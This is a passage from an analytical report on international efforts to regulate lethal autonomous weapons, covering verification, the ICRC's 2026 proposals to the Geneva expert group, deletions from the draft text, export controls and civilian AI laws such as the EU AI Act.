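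More intrusive inspection needs political conditions that do not exist now. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification depends on "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without formal monitoring. Even two governments that trusted each other enough to count missiles would struggle to compare software, because neither could be sure that the version it inspected was the one it would face in a war.

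States could still check some things. Observers could watch a drone lose its radio link and see whether it lands, though its owner could change the setting the next day. Investigators could ask for its logs after a suspicious strike. In peacetime, purchase records may be more useful than either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a report on this to GGE delegates in March 2026. According to UNODA, the event's organisers pointed out that when armies buy a weapon, they conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will share the work. A signed contract that requires a working abort command is harder to change quietly than a setting, and auditors can often read it even when foreign inspectors cannot.

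Rules on policing would be the easiest to check, at least in countries with independent courts. Someone gassed by a turret can sue, and a judge can order the police to hand over the turret's settings. Rules on targeting software would be the hardest, because people on a target list rarely know they are on it.

### The Red Cross proposals

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked the GGE to insert two provisions that would settle much of what a two-tier treaty prohibits and what it only regulates. The first would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. Its wording follows the Mine Ban Treaty but also covers weapons "used" in this way, not only those designed for it. The second would limit the targets of all LAWS to "military objectives by nature". The GGE adopted neither.

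The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the laws of war. It is concerned about civilians and about fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon that keeps attacking such fighters could breach the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors.

The limit on objects depends on how IHL defines a military objective. An object can qualify by its nature, like a tank, missile, military radar or warship; by its location, like a bridge on a supply route; or by its use or intended use, like a school where soldiers sleep. A tank's nature doesn't change, but the soldiers may leave the school before the weapon arrives, and the school may then no longer qualify. The ICRC has the same concern about a bus that has stopped carrying troops.

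The ICRC says earlier versions of the GGE's text already contained this limit, and cites the December 2025 draft. But that draft was looser, because states were to restrict LAWS to "military objects", which an army could read as including the school for as long as soldiers slept there.

The states that opposed new prohibitions mostly did so in general terms. Russia said it saw no convincing case for any. India warned in September against stigmatising emerging technologies and said states face different security realities. In its statement of 4 September, Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards any binding instrument. The United States wanted more time to explain how existing IHL applies.

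A more specific objection is that IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters. A country with a small army might want autonomous drones to stop infantry from crossing a minefield at night, in a place that every civilian left years ago, where the risk to civilians could be very low. But soldiers also surrender and lie wounded on battlefields without civilians, probably more often than anywhere else, so the objection addresses only part of the ICRC's case. Under the proposed ban, the country could still use remotely controlled drones against the same infantry.

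The limit to military objectives by nature is harder to defend as written. A cheap camera drone that an enemy uses to direct artillery is a civilian product by nature, and arguably becomes a military objective only through its use. A strict reading could prevent an army from shooting it down automatically, and few people would think that benefits civilians. A pickup truck with a machine gun mounted on it raises the same question. Negotiators could solve much of the problem with an exception for uncrewed objects approaching a defended position.

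Both provisions also apply only to LAWS. If states keep the condition that a system must be able to cause loss of life, the ban might not cover a machine that blinds people or gasses them outdoors, though the ICRC intends the ban to protect people from autonomous weapons generally.

### What left the Geneva text

The December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It let them keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception like those in the mine and cluster munitions treaties. The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He added that the subject might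 return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia, which had wanted the text to address transfers, mentioned the risk that buyers would divert weapons to others.

The paragraph would have done less about repurposing than its subject suggests. It covered only weapons with no lawful use, and an army can lawfully use a tank-hunting drone even if the next owner loads a profile of a person. It would not have covered a surveillance tower at all. The paragraph was valuable mainly because it applied to sellers as well as users, and a future version could call on sellers to assess what a buyer is likely to do with a weapon.

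For repurposing, losing the December draft's provision on reviewing modified weapons is more serious. After the adoption, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the report. The American delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modifications, according to the United Nations transcript. The report therefore gives no specific instruction to an army that retrains a classifier or changes a warhead, although the army's existing duties under Article 36 and its own policies remain. Since the United States already requires such reviews in its own directive, they are one of the more promising subjects for the next round of talks.

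Human Rights Watch also reported that the final text removed references to design and development and narrowed its legal basis from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. The December draft would have required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing a weapon. Without this requirement, manufacturers have less reason to build in a limit that a later owner cannot remove. Leaving out human rights law matters most when an army passes equipment to the police.

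IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarised a Washington Post report of another deletion. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, and the changes removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. A duty to check every target would have turned autonomous weapons into human-approved ones, so it would be surprising if the draft had required this. The closest provision in the December version called for a human to assess legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of identification, selection and engagement, which a commander could have done before launch.

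### Export controls and AI laws

A weapons treaty does not cover the tower, the camera drone or the classifier when a company first sells them. A government can use export controls to stop such a sale or attach conditions to it. The main international list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members apply the list through their own laws but are not legally bound to follow it. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, can block updates to the list.

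The list covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some with shorter flight times that can handle strong gusts. Many consumer quadcopters fall below these limits. China, which makes most of them, has had its own export rules since September 2023. It requires licences for certain parts, such as some thermal cameras, and forbids exports of civilian drones for military use. Resellers weaken these rules, as they weakened DJI's halt on sales.

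EU law has a broader rule for surveillance tools, which tests the buyer's purpose instead of the product's. Under a 2021 regulation, a government can require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or IHL. But the goods must be specially designed for covert surveillance through information or telecommunication systems, so a visible camera on a border tower probably doesn't qualify. A 2019 EU regulation requires licences to export some fixed equipment that spreads tear gas over a wide area, so the launcher could need a licence even if the tower doesn't.

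The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. It does not apply to AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the act covers a police force's use of targeting software taken over from an army, though it does not cover an army's use of a tower taken over from the police.

In peacetime, the act would probably do more to regulate the tower than anything agreed in Geneva. It classes AI that detects people for border control as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It also covers repurposing, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A border force that used a wildlife camera to detect people could not leave those duties to the company that sold it. But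 the act has no rule on whether software may fire tear gas, and its high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for border and police systems.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also leaves out systems used only for defence. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights when public authorities use AI, which would include ordinary police. But it excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security, so a government that called its border a national security matter could avoid much of it. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it had not reached that number by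 mid-2025.

### UN talks outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly can discuss all of these subjects together because its discussions are not limited to armed conflict or weapons. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Delegates there discussed human rights, ethics and security risks as well as IHL, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. The consultations were informal and produced no rules.

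The UN General Assembly has a separate process for other military AI, and rules on Lavender or Maven would fit best there. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe it as a new forum for discussing international norms. Governments and outside groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges under an Assembly resolution, according to AI Catalog's *Human Rights Watch briefs UN on risks of AI*. The forum could discuss a duty to verify machine-made target lists, but so far it has no mandate to negotiate one, and an Assembly resolution would not be binding.

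Support for voluntary principles has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The successor was meant to put the earlier principles into practice, so some governments may have accepted the principles only while doing so required very little of them.
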